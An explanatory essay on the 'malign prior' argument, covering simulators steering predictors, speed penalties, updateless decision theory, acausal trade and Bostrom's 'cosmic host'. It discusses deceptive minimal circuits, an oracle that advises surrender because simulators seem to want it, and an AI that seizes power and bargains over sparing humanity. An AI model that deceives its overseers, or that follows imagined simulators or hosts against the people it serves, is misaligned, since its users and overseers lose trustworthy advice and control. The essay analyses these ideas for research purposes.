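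In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this kind of weakness in AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts with the universal distribution and chooses actions based on those predictions. They try to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur.

Wyeth compares the malign prior with an argument for God: you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe because it cares about beings like you, and you should find out what it wants. He once assumed that a preference for simplicity would rule this out. He now thinks that Solomonoff induction gives the argument more weight than we might, because it really would assign a low probability to being a thinking being.

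He nevertheless lists many obstacles for the simulators. Their universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself, because a program that spelled out what intelligence is could be used to find us directly. It probably has to evolve fairly early, since pointers to very late times may be long, though Xu is less worried about this because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The inhabitants must also have enough computing power to influence other universes and must want to do so, although Wyeth suspects that wanting this is a philosophical mistake. They may have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't fully predict.

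The base world must also meet conditions. It must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it. But its inhabitants must be able to reason at least roughly about the simulators, or they won't respond to what the simulators want. In the accounting above, each condition that only one universe in a thousand meets adds about 10 bits to the simulators' route, so eight independent conditions would add about 80 bits.

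Wyeth doesn't think any of this refutes the argument. But he sees no large advantage for the simulators even if they meet every condition, and he expects any advantage to shrink as observations accumulate. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. He also notes that any machine we could build would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to it.

### Forecasts and policies

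Christiano's predictor is in the same position as the forecaster who had to announce red or green while a thousand simulated copies did the same. If the simulators' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the direct program and all predict red, the predictor gives red a probability of 99.9%. This misleads the base-world instance, but it is accurate under the predictor's weighting, since 99.9% of the measure belongs to instances that will see red. Someone who thinks the weights are facts about reality should therefore expect red.

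An updateless agent also considers how much its choice matters in each program, so it need not do what the simulators want even if Christiano is right about the predictor's forecasts. In a 2024 post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi drops the Solomonoff prior from the argument and instead asks how much is at stake in each world.

Readers of Wyeth's post disagreed about how far a better decision theory could help. One suggested that an agent could adopt a policy of never giving simulators what they want. The simulators would then have no reason to simulate it, so it could expect to find itself in fewer simulations. Another reader objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose such a policy, and it gets those beliefs from the malign prior. The first reader replied that the beliefs should include how simulators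 would react to each policy. This helps only if the simulators can predict the agent's policy and the agent's prior correctly describes their reaction. It doesn't help a pure predictor, which has no policy to choose and can only report what its weighted hypotheses predict.

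## Whether penalising computation weakens or strengthens simulators

Penalising slow programs might keep simulators from influencing a predictor, because a program that must run a whole universe before it prints anything useful gets less weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses this defence but does not present it as complete. How well the defence works depends on whether the simulators' universe takes longer to run than ours.

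### How much time simulators need

Before simulators can influence a forecast, they have to evolve, gain control of their universe, work out its physics and study other worlds well enough to know what to print. Simplicity weighting doesn't penalise the time this takes, but under speed weighting every stage adds to the running time that is penalised.

However, the penalty for all four stages together is only slightly larger than the penalty for the longest one, because the running times add and the penalty is the logarithm of their total. Suppose evolution takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, gaining control 2²¹⁰, physics 2¹⁸⁰ and the study of other worlds 2²²⁰. The total is slightly more than 2²²⁰ steps, so the penalty is about 220 bits. Adding the four logarithms would wrongly give 810 bits.

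A program that runs our own universe also takes time, so it is penalised too, and only the difference between its penalty and the simulators' matters. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019) suggests that simulating every atom in the observable universe at its natural speed may take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second. At that rate, the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang take about 4 × 10⁹⁷ operations, a penalty of 324 bits. The simulators in the example would therefore gain 104 bits from speed weighting. If their universe took 2⁴²⁴ steps instead, they would lose 100 bits. Even that might not stop them, since they may save several hundred bits by copying only important predictors.

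Our universe could be much slower to run than this. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites work by Ringel and Kovrizhin, who showed that one quantum phenomenon would be exponentially hard to simulate on a classical computer. If a program has to follow every quantum particle exactly, its penalty could approach 10⁸⁰ bits. Simulators who produced the same camera data with a rough approximation would then have an overwhelming advantage over the exact program. But they would also have to compete with programs that approximate our universe without simulators.

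### Cohen and Christiano on optimising for speed

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether simulators would be better at finding such approximations. They were discussing Cohen's design for an AI that penalises its models of the world for the computation they use. Cohen hoped a suitable penalty would exclude models containing agents with their own aims.

Christiano objected that a fast approximation of our physics is much longer than the exact laws because it needs many special shortcuts. For example, the laws might take 16,000 bits and the approximation a million. A program that lists all the shortcuts would need the full million bits. Agents in a simple universe could instead infer our laws from the data, design the shortcuts themselves and run the result, so the program for their universe doesn't have to list any shortcuts. Christiano concluded that these agents could concentrate on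 speed, while the predictor has to trade speed against length.

Cohen replied that nobody can avoid this trade-off. Anyone choosing from an infinite list of algorithms has to favour those near the beginning, and reordering the list amounts to choosing a different universal computer. The agents would improve their order by learning from observations, but the predictor learns from the same observations. Christiano answered that reasoning does more than learning from observations does, because someone who knows the laws can work out which approximations should be accurate before testing any of them.

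Cohen then suggested that a short program could search for the best fast approximation. Christiano thought a brute-force search would have almost no weight, and arithmetic supports this. Trying every program of a million bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so the search saves a million bits of length but adds about a million bits to the penalty for running time. A search is worthwhile only if it can skip nearly all the candidates. Christiano expected the best searches of this kind to involve reasoning agents. Cohen suspected that some powerful search methods are short and don't need agents, but he had no specific algorithm in mind.

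They also disagreed about overhead. Agents inside a simulated universe have to run their prediction algorithm on a computer built in that universe, which should be slower than running it directly. Cohen was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that evolved life would cause an extreme slowdown. A doubling adds only one bit to the penalty, so his case depends on the extreme slowdown.

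Christiano imagined laws of physics with a bug that let the inhabitants run code directly on the underlying computer without losing speed. Dai pointed out that some universal computers don't allow this, and Christiano agreed. He also accepted that the penalty on computation probably rules out whole alien civilisations, though not simpler programs that do science. This concession supports speed weighting as a defence against simulators, but a program that does science could still have aims of its own.

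Christiano thought penalties on computation would work reliably only if the measure depended almost entirely on running time rather than program length. Dai noticed that the penalty in Cohen's design stays fixed while evidence accumulates, so a slow model that predicts better will eventually outweigh a faster one. For example, a model with a 300-bit disadvantage catches up after 300 days if its predictions are one bit better each day. Cohen replied that the penalty still favours the faster of two equally accurate models.

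*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, 2019) penalises memory instead of time. It assumes that accurate models that track the AI's effects on the outside world need more memory than the true model of its task. As evidence that larger systems need more memory to model, it reports that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. The same reasoning would count against a program that has to hold both the simulators' universe and a model of ours.

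### Slow searches inside fast programs

Another objection is that a fast program may contain a search that doesn't itself favour speed. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument about AI training in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* A minimal circuit is the smallest network of logic gates that performs a task. A deceptive circuit would behave well in training and then pursue something else. Checking whether training has ended takes extra computation, which is a reason to hope that a minimal circuit would never be deceptive.

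Hubinger considers a task made up of many different learning problems. A table of ready-made answers becomes too large, so the quickest approach may be to search for a suitable method for each problem and then run it. Suppose the fastest method takes a million steps to find and 10 to run, while a simple method takes 1,000 steps to find and 500 to run. The totals are 1,000,010 and 1,500 steps, so a program selected for speed uses the simple method. If simple methods tend to be deceptive, the speed penalty hasn't prevented deception.

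The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the fastest program could leave out the search and contain the right methods from the start. Hubinger answered that this fails if there are too many problems. For example, he would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve faster than a general method that repeatedly steps downhill. Shah still expected very good shortcuts to be faster than learning. Hubinger's proof also assumes that a fast search produces deceptive behaviour on at least one problem, so it doesn't show that such problems exist.

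The argument has a limit when applied to simulators, because a program can't finish before the computations inside it. A program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps therefore can't contain a universe that takes 2²²⁰ steps, though it can contain a reasoner that thinks about such universes without running them, like the summoned being in Kosoy's story.

Kosoy doesn't expect a penalty on running time to be a reliable defence against simulators. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that framing the problem around a predictor with unlimited computing power hides the fact that a real AI would reason about universes it could never simulate exactly. Penalising the time needed to run those universes doesn't stop an AI from reasoning about them, but it does change which universes have the most weight, and so which simulators the AI would take seriously.

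In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger doubts that speed penalties alone can solve such problems, though he thinks giving more weight to speed probably increases safety overall. He notes that working out how to deceive takes time, but a program with memory can do it once and then look up the answer.

### A mind without its history

Penalising computation also favours worlds that leave things out. Hubinger describes a predictor that learns from spheres bouncing in a box, where most collisions are between close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbouring pairs and makes mistakes once the spheres start to mix.

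A similar shortcut could apply to people. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* proposes a measure in which later steps of a computation count for less. A reader replied that such a measure could favour Boltzmann brains, because a program might compute your present brain in detail and only approximate the rest of the universe. In the extreme case, it would compute one mind for an hour and nothing else.

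Such a program is very fast, but it has to specify a person whose memories don't come from real events. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that the brain's memory capacity is at least in the petabyte range. A randomly assembled human mind should therefore take about a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, to describe. A person who actually lived can be described in far fewer bits by specifying the laws of nature and a pointer to that person.

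The next table uses Hutter's estimates for the laws and for the pointer to one person, and adds 20 bits to pick out one hour of a life. For the isolated mind, it assumes 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is within Turchin and colleagues' range of 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰.

| What the program runs | Operations | Time penalty | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe since the Big Bang | 4 × 10⁹⁷ | 324 bits | 16,131 bits |
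| One mind for one hour | 4 × 10²⁰ | 68 bits | 8 × 10¹⁵ bits |

Leaving out the universe reduces the running-time penalty by 256 bits but adds about 8 quadrillion bits of description, so the full history is a much better explanation under speed weighting. The isolated mind would have more weight only if its description fitted into about 2,000 bytes, roughly a page of text. An hour of thought surely uses more information than that, even if it doesn't use all of a person's memories.

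Leuenberger assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic. If they involve chance, describing the full history also requires specifying the chance events that shaped the person, which narrows the gap. But events that left no trace in the person's mind don't narrow it further, and the laws still explain why the person's memories fit together.

A steeper penalty could reverse the result. Dividing the weight by the square of the running time only doubles the saving to 512 bits. To reverse the result this way, we would have to divide by the running time raised to a power of about 30 trillion. But a penalty of one bit for every 10²⁰ operations would be enough. The full history would lose about 4 × 10⁷⁷ bits and an hour of one mind would lose about 4, so the isolated mind would have far more weight despite its enormous description.

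The isolated mind would also receive more weight than a full history that simulated every quantum particle exactly, which would take 10⁸⁰ bits. But it would receive less weight than an approximate history if the instructions for the approximation took up, say, a gigabyte, because that is only a millionth of the petabyte needed for the isolated mind. Ordinary speed weighting is therefore more likely to favour a complete but approximate history than a mind with no past.

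Simulators can run a history once, save a person's state and continue only that person. A program for their universe then produces this isolated mind without listing its memories, but its running time includes everything that happened before the simulation began. If this took 2²⁵⁰ steps, simulating one mind for an hour adds about 2⁶⁸ steps and simulating all of human history might add 2¹²⁰. The total is almost exactly 2²⁵⁰ either way, so speed weighting hardly favours the short simulation over the long one.

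### What a simulation costs the simulators

Short simulations do save the simulators' own resources, which limit how many simulations they run, whatever measure the simulated agent uses.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that simulators wouldn't have to compute every atom. They could add microscopic detail when somebody was about to look at it, and edit people's memories or rerun a few seconds if something went wrong. Most of the computation would then go into simulating brains. *Simulation Inferences* gives his rough estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for a whole world. If each mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, 10³⁶ operations could instead run almost 3 quadrillion separate one-hour simulations of a single mind.

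Turchin and colleagues conclude that low-computation simulations centred on one person should greatly outnumber complete simulations. They add that a simulation must still be detailed enough to support the person's thinking, and that simulations using less computation may have more glitches.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* applies this to an AI that people consult about important decisions. Matolcsi's simulators can save computation by copying only the AI and its observations, without the society it serves. The AI then concludes that it is probably in such a simulation and gives the advice the simulators want. A farmer who loses his land because of this advice asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail if they only wanted to influence the AI. The AI agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed. In this story, because the simulations can leave out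 the society, the AI and the people who rely on it reach different conclusions about whether they are in one.

Matolcsi thinks the same may be true of different moments in one person's life. Suppose simulators run equally many person-hours in full simulations of Earth and in simulations of single minds. People on the simulated Earths might spend one hour in 10 million thinking about the simulation hypothesis, while the single minds spend one in 100 on it because the subject interests the simulators. If every simulated hour counts equally, anyone thinking about the hypothesis would then be 100,000 times as likely to be in a single-mind simulation as in a full one. Matolcsi's best guess is that, while writing about the subject, he was in a temporary branch of a larger simulation, and that most of that simulation's branches would soon end.

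Estimates of the physical limits of computing support Matolcsi's view that simulated minds could far outnumber real ones. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) estimates that a computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the computing power physics allows, could simulate about 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains in real time. If one person in a million over a civilisation's whole history had such a computer and devoted one part in 10¹⁵ of its power to simulating minds, there would still be about 14,000 simulated minds for every real one.

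Counting minds gives the wrong answer if their weights differ. Leuenberger multiplies the ratio of simulated to real minds by the ratio of their average weights, which depend on how hard it is to extract a mind from a brain or from a computer. If extracting a mind from a computer takes 20 more bits than from a brain, the 14,000 simulated minds together have about 1% of the weight of one real mind.

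Turchin and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a mind's measure is proportional to the energy used to compute it. If a simulation uses a millionth of the energy of a brain, a billion such simulations have 1,000 times the measure of one real person. Simulators with a fixed energy supply could run more minds by making each one more efficient, but this wouldn't increase the total measure, which depends only on the total energy. They could also make each simulation wasteful on purpose to give it more measure.

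There is also disagreement about whether simulators would have the resources to simulate a detailed world. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated the energy or power needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at the lowest resolution that would match observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found even the least demanding version impossible for simulators in a universe with the same properties as ours. Edge and Brown (2026) responded in a commentary. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay about their response, grants that Vazza's calculations are technically impressive but says they don't address Bostrom's basic premise.

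Vazza's result has little bearing on simulators in a universe with different physics, as he acknowledges. It also doesn't apply to the reconstructions in Dai's comparison of two worlds with the same laws, because those are physical copies. A rebuilt planet needs a planet's worth of matter, but no computer has to calculate what its atoms do. Turchin and colleagues think a civilisation that controlled a galaxy could create millions of such inhabited worlds. To reach Dai's trillion, simulators would need about a million such galaxies. They also couldn't save resources by running one mind for an hour, since each copy needs an actual planet for as long as its history lasts.

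## Whether an updateless agent should let simulators steer it

Even if simulators have the resources to copy an agent a million times, the agent may have good reason to ignore them. Matolcsi argues this with a story in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people must either give in or go to war. For each option, they ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis.

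By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war, and the demands are costly and unjust, so war should have the better chance of approval. But simulating an oracle on its own takes little compute, so there could be a million simulated decisions of this importance for every real one. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and it suspects that the simulators want to influence real oracles that reason as it does.

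The oracle then estimates what the simulators value. Human values look unusual to it and the aliens' values look more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. The simulators can show a disapproving president to every simulated oracle that recommends war, and an approving one to every simulated oracle that recommends giving in. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to win approval, and humanity hands over its border planets.

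One reader objected that unknown simulators are as likely to favour one side as the other, so the oracle has no reason to change its answer. Matolcsi replied that almost all simulators, whatever their values, would want humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what the various simulators value and then serves those values.

### Stakes and probabilities

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking the oracle for a probability. The real decision determines what happens to a large part of a universe, while a simulated one affects only the resources that the simulators have set aside for it. Making the oracle assume that the people around it exist wouldn't be enough, because simulating everybody on Earth could still take few resources compared with what the simulators would gain.

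An updateless agent compares the stakes directly. Suppose one base-world instance controls resources R_b, in a world of weight w_b. There are also N simulated instances, each controlling resources R_s in a world of weight w_s. The base-world instance matters more than all the simulated ones together if

w_b × R_b > N × w_s × R_s.

If there are a million simulations, both worlds have the same weight, and the base-world instance controls a trillion times as much as each simulated one, an agent that counts instances is 99.9999% sure that it is in a simulation. Yet the base-world instance has a million times as much influence as all the simulated ones combined, so the agent should act almost entirely for its sake.

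If the measure covers moments as well as worlds, the agent has to use the weights of the moments its choice affects, regardless of how easy the agent itself is to locate.

The result changes if the simulators' world is much heavier than the base world. The next table uses the three invented worlds from the discussion of trade. O is the base world, and the simulators live in either S, which is simpler but slower, or F, which is more complicated but faster. The figures give the combined influence of a million simulations, relative to 1 for the base-world instance.

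| Measure | Simulators in S | Simulators in F |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity weighting | 10⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Speed weighting | 10⁻²¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Equal caring | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

In this example, the base world stops counting for more in the agent's decision once the simulators' world has about a million times its weight. Under simplicity weighting, a description only 20 bits shorter is enough to give the simulators' world that much weight. Comparing stakes therefore protects the agent against large numbers of simulations that each take little compute, but not against simulators whose world has far more weight.

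### The reverse Pascal's wager

Matolcsi thinks that simulators almost certainly exist, but he acts as if they didn't, because his choices matter much more if they don't. This reverses Pascal's argument that people should live as if God exists because the stakes are much higher if he does.

He suspected that he was in a simulation that was about to end, perhaps after a message of thanks appeared in the sky, but he wouldn't have taken a $100 bet that the message would appear. Money is useless in a simulation that is about to end, and it can do little good in one that somebody runs for fun. It is worth more in a full simulation of Earth, where people really suffer, and most in the base world, where it could help humanity survive and spread.

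Matolcsi had doubted this argument two months earlier, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), because he thought most of the value at stake might come from simulators who would give us a tiny part of a vastly bigger universe. In the post about the oracle, he answered that if the simulators' universe is that big, even more depends on the decisions of the unsimulated agents who live in it.

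His answer is strongest when the simulators once faced the same kind of decision. Suppose a civilisation spends a thousandth of its universe's resources on simulating its own early history. The early decisions that allowed it to survive and spread controlled all of the universe's resources, while the simulated decisions together control at most a thousandth of them. Both sets of decisions are in the same universe, so its weight cancels out of the comparison. But if the simulators' universe never contained an agent like the one they simulate, it has no early decisions that outweigh the simulated ones.

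The reverse wager also assumes that the agent cares about the world as a whole. An agent that cares only about what it will experience next has no reason to discount a short simulation. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish people, though he suspects ordinary selfishness isn't coherent when there are many copies of the same person.

A reader suggested building an oracle that would ignore simulations because it tries to give accurate answers only to its makers in the base world. But its designers would have to define what counts as a simulation, and it isn't clear how. If an AI learns its goals from people, simulators could also mislead it about those goals before it had any stakes to compare, because they control what the simulated people seem to want.

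### Influence as trade

Simulators can give the agent more at stake by offering rewards in their own world. In the story, they offered only the sight of an approving president, which took almost no resources to provide and did nothing for humanity. Matolcsi thinks an offer of something the agent really values is a fair deal and should influence the agent's decision.

Let c be what the base-world instance gives up by doing as the simulators wish, and r the reward for each simulated instance that does the same. The agent gains if

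N × w_s × r > w_b × c.

This is the agent's half of the trade condition, and the rewards are what the simulators offer in exchange. If the border planets are worth 10 Earths and both worlds have equal weight, the simulators must give more than 10 Earths in total. They can give it all to one instance or divide it among a million. If all the simulations contain the same choice and value adds up linearly, running more of them doesn't reduce the total reward needed for the agent to cooperate.

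If the simulators live in S and the agent uses simplicity weighting, the difference in weight makes the 10 Earths worth about 50 million tonnes of rock in S to the agent. It should accept any larger amount in exchange. The simulators could then get ten planets for a hill's worth of rock without tricking the agent, because the trade is a gain by the agent's own weights.

Simulators can trick an updateless agent into a bad trade if it gives worlds the wrong weights. A reader of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* described a malign prior as one that leads to bad acausal trades. Suppose an agent's prior gives the simulators' world a thousand times the weight it should. The agent will then give up 100 units in its own world for 1 unit in theirs, because it counts that unit as 1,000. The reader added that a world's inhabitants can exploit any prior that gives their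 world too much weight, not just the simplicity prior. Even an agent with a caring measure can regret such a trade if it later decides that it never cared that much about simple worlds.

### Paying an AI to spare humanity

Humans might one day make offers like this themselves. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi develops an idea he traces to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity could then simulate many civilisations that are about to build their own superintelligence, including some in which an AI with other goals seizes power.

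If such an AI lets the simulated humans live freely on their planet, the real humans give it ten planets outside the simulation. If it doesn't, it gets at most a computer to run on. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it may give up one planet for the prospect of ten. Matolcsi would reduce the number of planets the AI receives in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over.

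Let p be the share of the measure belonging to worlds where humans stay in control, and suppose an AI takes over in the rest. If the humans in each of their worlds hand over ten planets in total, the AI gains from sparing humanity when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If p is only 1%, the humans in each of their worlds must hand over more than 99 planets.

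The humans save fewer planets than they give up, even after weighting by measure. Someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people should therefore reject the scheme. Matolcsi supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and one surviving Earth matters more to him than ten extra planets in a future that already has billions. The exchange relies on this difference in values, despite the word "bamboozle" in his title.

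The AI may have to give up more than one planet, because it might want to turn all of Earth into factories, and leaving people alive could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss could be up to one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute for humanity to give about one part in 10 million, which would again suffice if p is above 1/11.

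### How many worlds survive

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that p might be far too small. Being 20% confident that humanity will succeed doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches that start from today. Present conditions may already have settled the outcome, so that nearly all branches end the same way. If survival would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, p is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares estimated that the survivors could then hardly get a single star for the others, even if they traded away all the matter they had.

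The share of surviving worlds is larger if we include branches that separated from ours long ago. Quantum events can affect which people are born, and a few different people could change how a civilisation develops AI. Participants in the discussion pointed out that Soares's own work on AI safety suggests small changes can matter. If his life's work lowers the risk by even one in 10 billion, and a single random event determined whether he was born, that event changed p by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

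Soares agreed that random events several decades ago could have made a large difference. But he thought that survivors in such distant branches would have far more lost worlds to rescue and would care less about ours. They also wouldn't know which lost worlds exist. If they simulated plausible histories at random, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matched a real civilisation, the resources they offered would be divided among so many histories that no real AI would change its behaviour.

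Soares later withdrew this last argument, after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they tried to write down what they disagreed about. Instead of inventing lost civilisations, survivors can wait until real aliens in their part of the universe are about to launch a dangerous AI, and use those aliens as their sample. Soares still thought this amounted to an AI selling its makers to local aliens. Some aliens might treat the people they bought kindly, but others would buy them for their own reasons, so he expected the result to be strange rather than nice.

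It is also uncertain whether the survivors would keep their side of the bargain. They would already be safe, like the agent who sees heads in counterfactual mugging. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he feared that after a million comfortable years he would no longer see the point. Dai compared this to a child promising to spend his future wealth on comic books, and doubted that the adult would feel bound by the promise. Matolcsi thought an adult might keep it if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. In the same discussion, Dai said he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, though he still knew of no better specific theory.

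### Whether the number of simulations matters

Several readers thought that running millions of simulations added nothing to the proposal. The reward condition supports this view, because only the total number of planets matters to an AI that values them linearly. A million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same to it as one simulation that gives it ten million.

Matolcsi agreed, but doubted that the first AI able to take over the world would reason so neatly. An AI that mainly wants to survive would care a lot about how likely it was to be in a simulation whose operators might switch it off. He would therefore run many simulations in case their number influenced such an AI. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, warned that anyone else could exploit such an AI the same way, and perhaps take everything it had.

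Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that the AI, after winning, could also run simulations, with so many copies of its young self that each would be nearly certain it wasn't in one of humanity's simulations. This might work on an AI that acts on whichever possibility seems most likely. But if nothing of value depends on what the extra copies do, they don't change the value of accepting or refusing humanity's offer, so the offer is as good as before. To cancel it, the AI would have to reward its copies for refusing. Matolcsi expected humans to outbid an AI that valued every planet equally, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth.

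### Refusing to be influenced

An agent could also follow the suggestion of one of Wyeth's readers and never do what simulators want, so that those who hope to influence it have no reason to simulate it.

The refusal has to be very reliable to deter simulators. If copying the agent uses resources they value at k, they gain g when it gives in, and they expect it to give in with probability q, then copying is worthwhile whenever q × g is greater than k. When g is 100 times k, an agent that gives in one time in fifty is still worth copying. Even a reliable refusal does not discourage people who run simulations for other reasons, such as studying history.

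The other reader's objection, that a malign prior has already shaped the beliefs behind any such policy, is hard to escape. To the agent, the simulators' influence looks like ordinary knowledge about the world. Its model might suddenly predict that nearly every available action will lead to disaster, and the agent can't simply decide to act independently of its beliefs. Even a suspicion that its beliefs are misleading would be a belief produced by the same model.

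An updateless agent can partly protect itself from simulators by refusing to be steered, if its prior correctly describes how they react to each policy. Simulators who can predict the refusal won't run the simulation. But the prior may also include simulators who punish refusal whether or not they expect it.

Refusal works against simulators who respond to the agent's policy, but stubborn simulators may punish refusal regardless. Suppose the base-world instance loses 1 unit by giving in, and stubborn simulators take 10 units from the agent if it refuses. Refusal is then the better policy only if the prior gives their worlds less than a tenth of the base world's weight. If it gives them more than that, an updateless agent will give in.

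A causal agent can't make even this partial defence. By the time it chooses, the simulators have either started a simulation or not, and its choice can't change that. So it gives in if it thinks it is probably in a simulation, and simulators who can predict this have a good reason to create one. It could benefit from refusing only if it committed to refusing before they made their prediction.

A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post argued that causal agents should be safe from acausal trades because they act only for the sake of the world they believe they are in, and that experience should eventually correct a mistaken belief about which world that is. Another replied that simulators don't need the agent to value a distant world. They can run so many copies of the agent that 99.9% of its instances are in simulations, and reward the copies that obey. A causal agent will then obey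 because it expects to receive the reward itself.

The agent may learn from experience too late. Until the reward is due, its simulated and base-world instances see the same things. The simulators might ask for something irreversible, such as building an AI that serves them and giving it control. The base-world instance would discover that no reward was coming only after it had given up control. The first participant answered that the agent would learn something from every broken promise. Threats might remain believable for longer than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the simulators would have carried them out.

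Matolcsi's plan for sparing humanity tries to use a causal AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Before the AI becomes clever enough to find out, it has to change its own code so that it can never harm people. A causal AI that learned it was in the base world before making this change would have no reason to keep the bargain. An updateless AI could keep it even after learning this, as long as it expected humans elsewhere to reward only AIs that would do so.

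An agent that refused everything would also refuse good offers. Soares thought that a sensible AI should ignore threats, and that Matolcsi's plan might be a threat to an AI that cares about what its copies experience. Creating many copies that will fare badly unless they obey could leave such an AI worse off than if nobody had simulated it. Matolcsi answered that every AI in his simulations should end up glad to exist, including those that refused. On this view, the agent should not be influenced by simulators that make it worse off than if they had left it alone. Otherwise, it can consider their offer like any other trade.

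### Deference to a cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to let distant civilisations influence our decisions. He argues in a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), that a set of very powerful beings probably dominates the cosmos. These might include simulators, advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He calls them the cosmic host, and suggests that their preferences or agreements may form norms that apply even where they have no direct control.

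The host could enforce such norms indirectly by making what it does in its own regions depend on how it expects us to act in ours. If we care about those regions, or might later come within its reach, we have a prudential reason to comply. This is the same mechanism as in Matolcsi's simulations, except that the host needn't simulate us to form its expectations.

Bostrom also gives moral reasons for respecting the host's norms. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment on a train should respect the others' wish to keep the window open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host's norms might also be part of what morality is. And if moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion, beings who understand almost everything better than we do probably understand morality better too.

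He therefore thinks we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms and doesn't insist too much on getting its own way. It would also be better than we are at working out what those norms require. This comes close to the policy Matolcsi expected nearly all simulators to want. Matolcsi said he too would like to make deals with simulators, but only reasonable ones that give humanity a fair share of the value.

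The strength of the prudential reason to defer depends on the measure. Under simplicity weighting, even a tiny favour from the inhabitants of S would justify an agent in O deferring to them completely. But, as with trade, O matters so little to them that they may not bother to respond, in which case the agent gains nothing by deferring.

Speed weighting gives less weight to hosts that check on us by running our world. Any universe that contains a full simulation of ours must run for at least as many steps, so it can outweigh ours only if its program is shorter. A faster universe such as F could have enormous weight, but its inhabitants couldn't run all of O, so they would have to settle for simulating a few important minds or predicting our behaviour by reasoning.

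If the measure represents how much an agent cares about each world, an agent that gives 99% of its weight to its own world and 1% to the host's should defer only if the host's favours add more than 99 times as much value in the host's world as the agent loses in its own by deferring. An agent that spreads its concern evenly over many worlds has more reason to defer, if most of those worlds follow the same norms.

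Bostrom discusses a related question about quantum branches. Suppose a quantum coin toss determines whether a simulator that would run a million copies of us ever exists. If only one outcome is real, there is about a 50% chance that we are in a simulation. If both branches exist, almost all observers like us are simulated, so we should be nearly certain that we are too. Yet the weighted number of simulated copies is 500,000 either way. An agent that adds up the effects of its choices across both branches therefore has no more reason to defer to the simulator than it would if only one outcome were real.

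A measure also affects who has a say in the norms. Bostrom lists possible voting systems for the host, including one vote for each civilisation and one for each joule of usable energy. He warns against insisting on the one that seems fairest to us. But an updateless agent has to choose its weights before it can calculate whether deference is worthwhile. Members of the host with different caring measures may not even agree on which members matter most.

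*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, doubts that the host's preferences would always count as norms. It calls a rule domination if the rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort. That would describe a host whose power over us came entirely from living in a universe with a very short program. We might still be wise to obey it, but Bostrom's comparison with fellow passengers on a train would no longer apply.

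The essay also identifies five assumptions that Bostrom's argument depends on. Advanced civilisations must be rational and able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences must also give us a reason to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 3%.

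A figure like that wouldn't make an updateless agent ignore the host, since high enough stakes could make up for it. But if the agent has no idea whether an action would please or offend the host, the action's expected reward is zero, however much the host could give. Bostrom accepts that we know little about what cosmic norms require, and suggests imagining how our choices would look to a disinterested observer.
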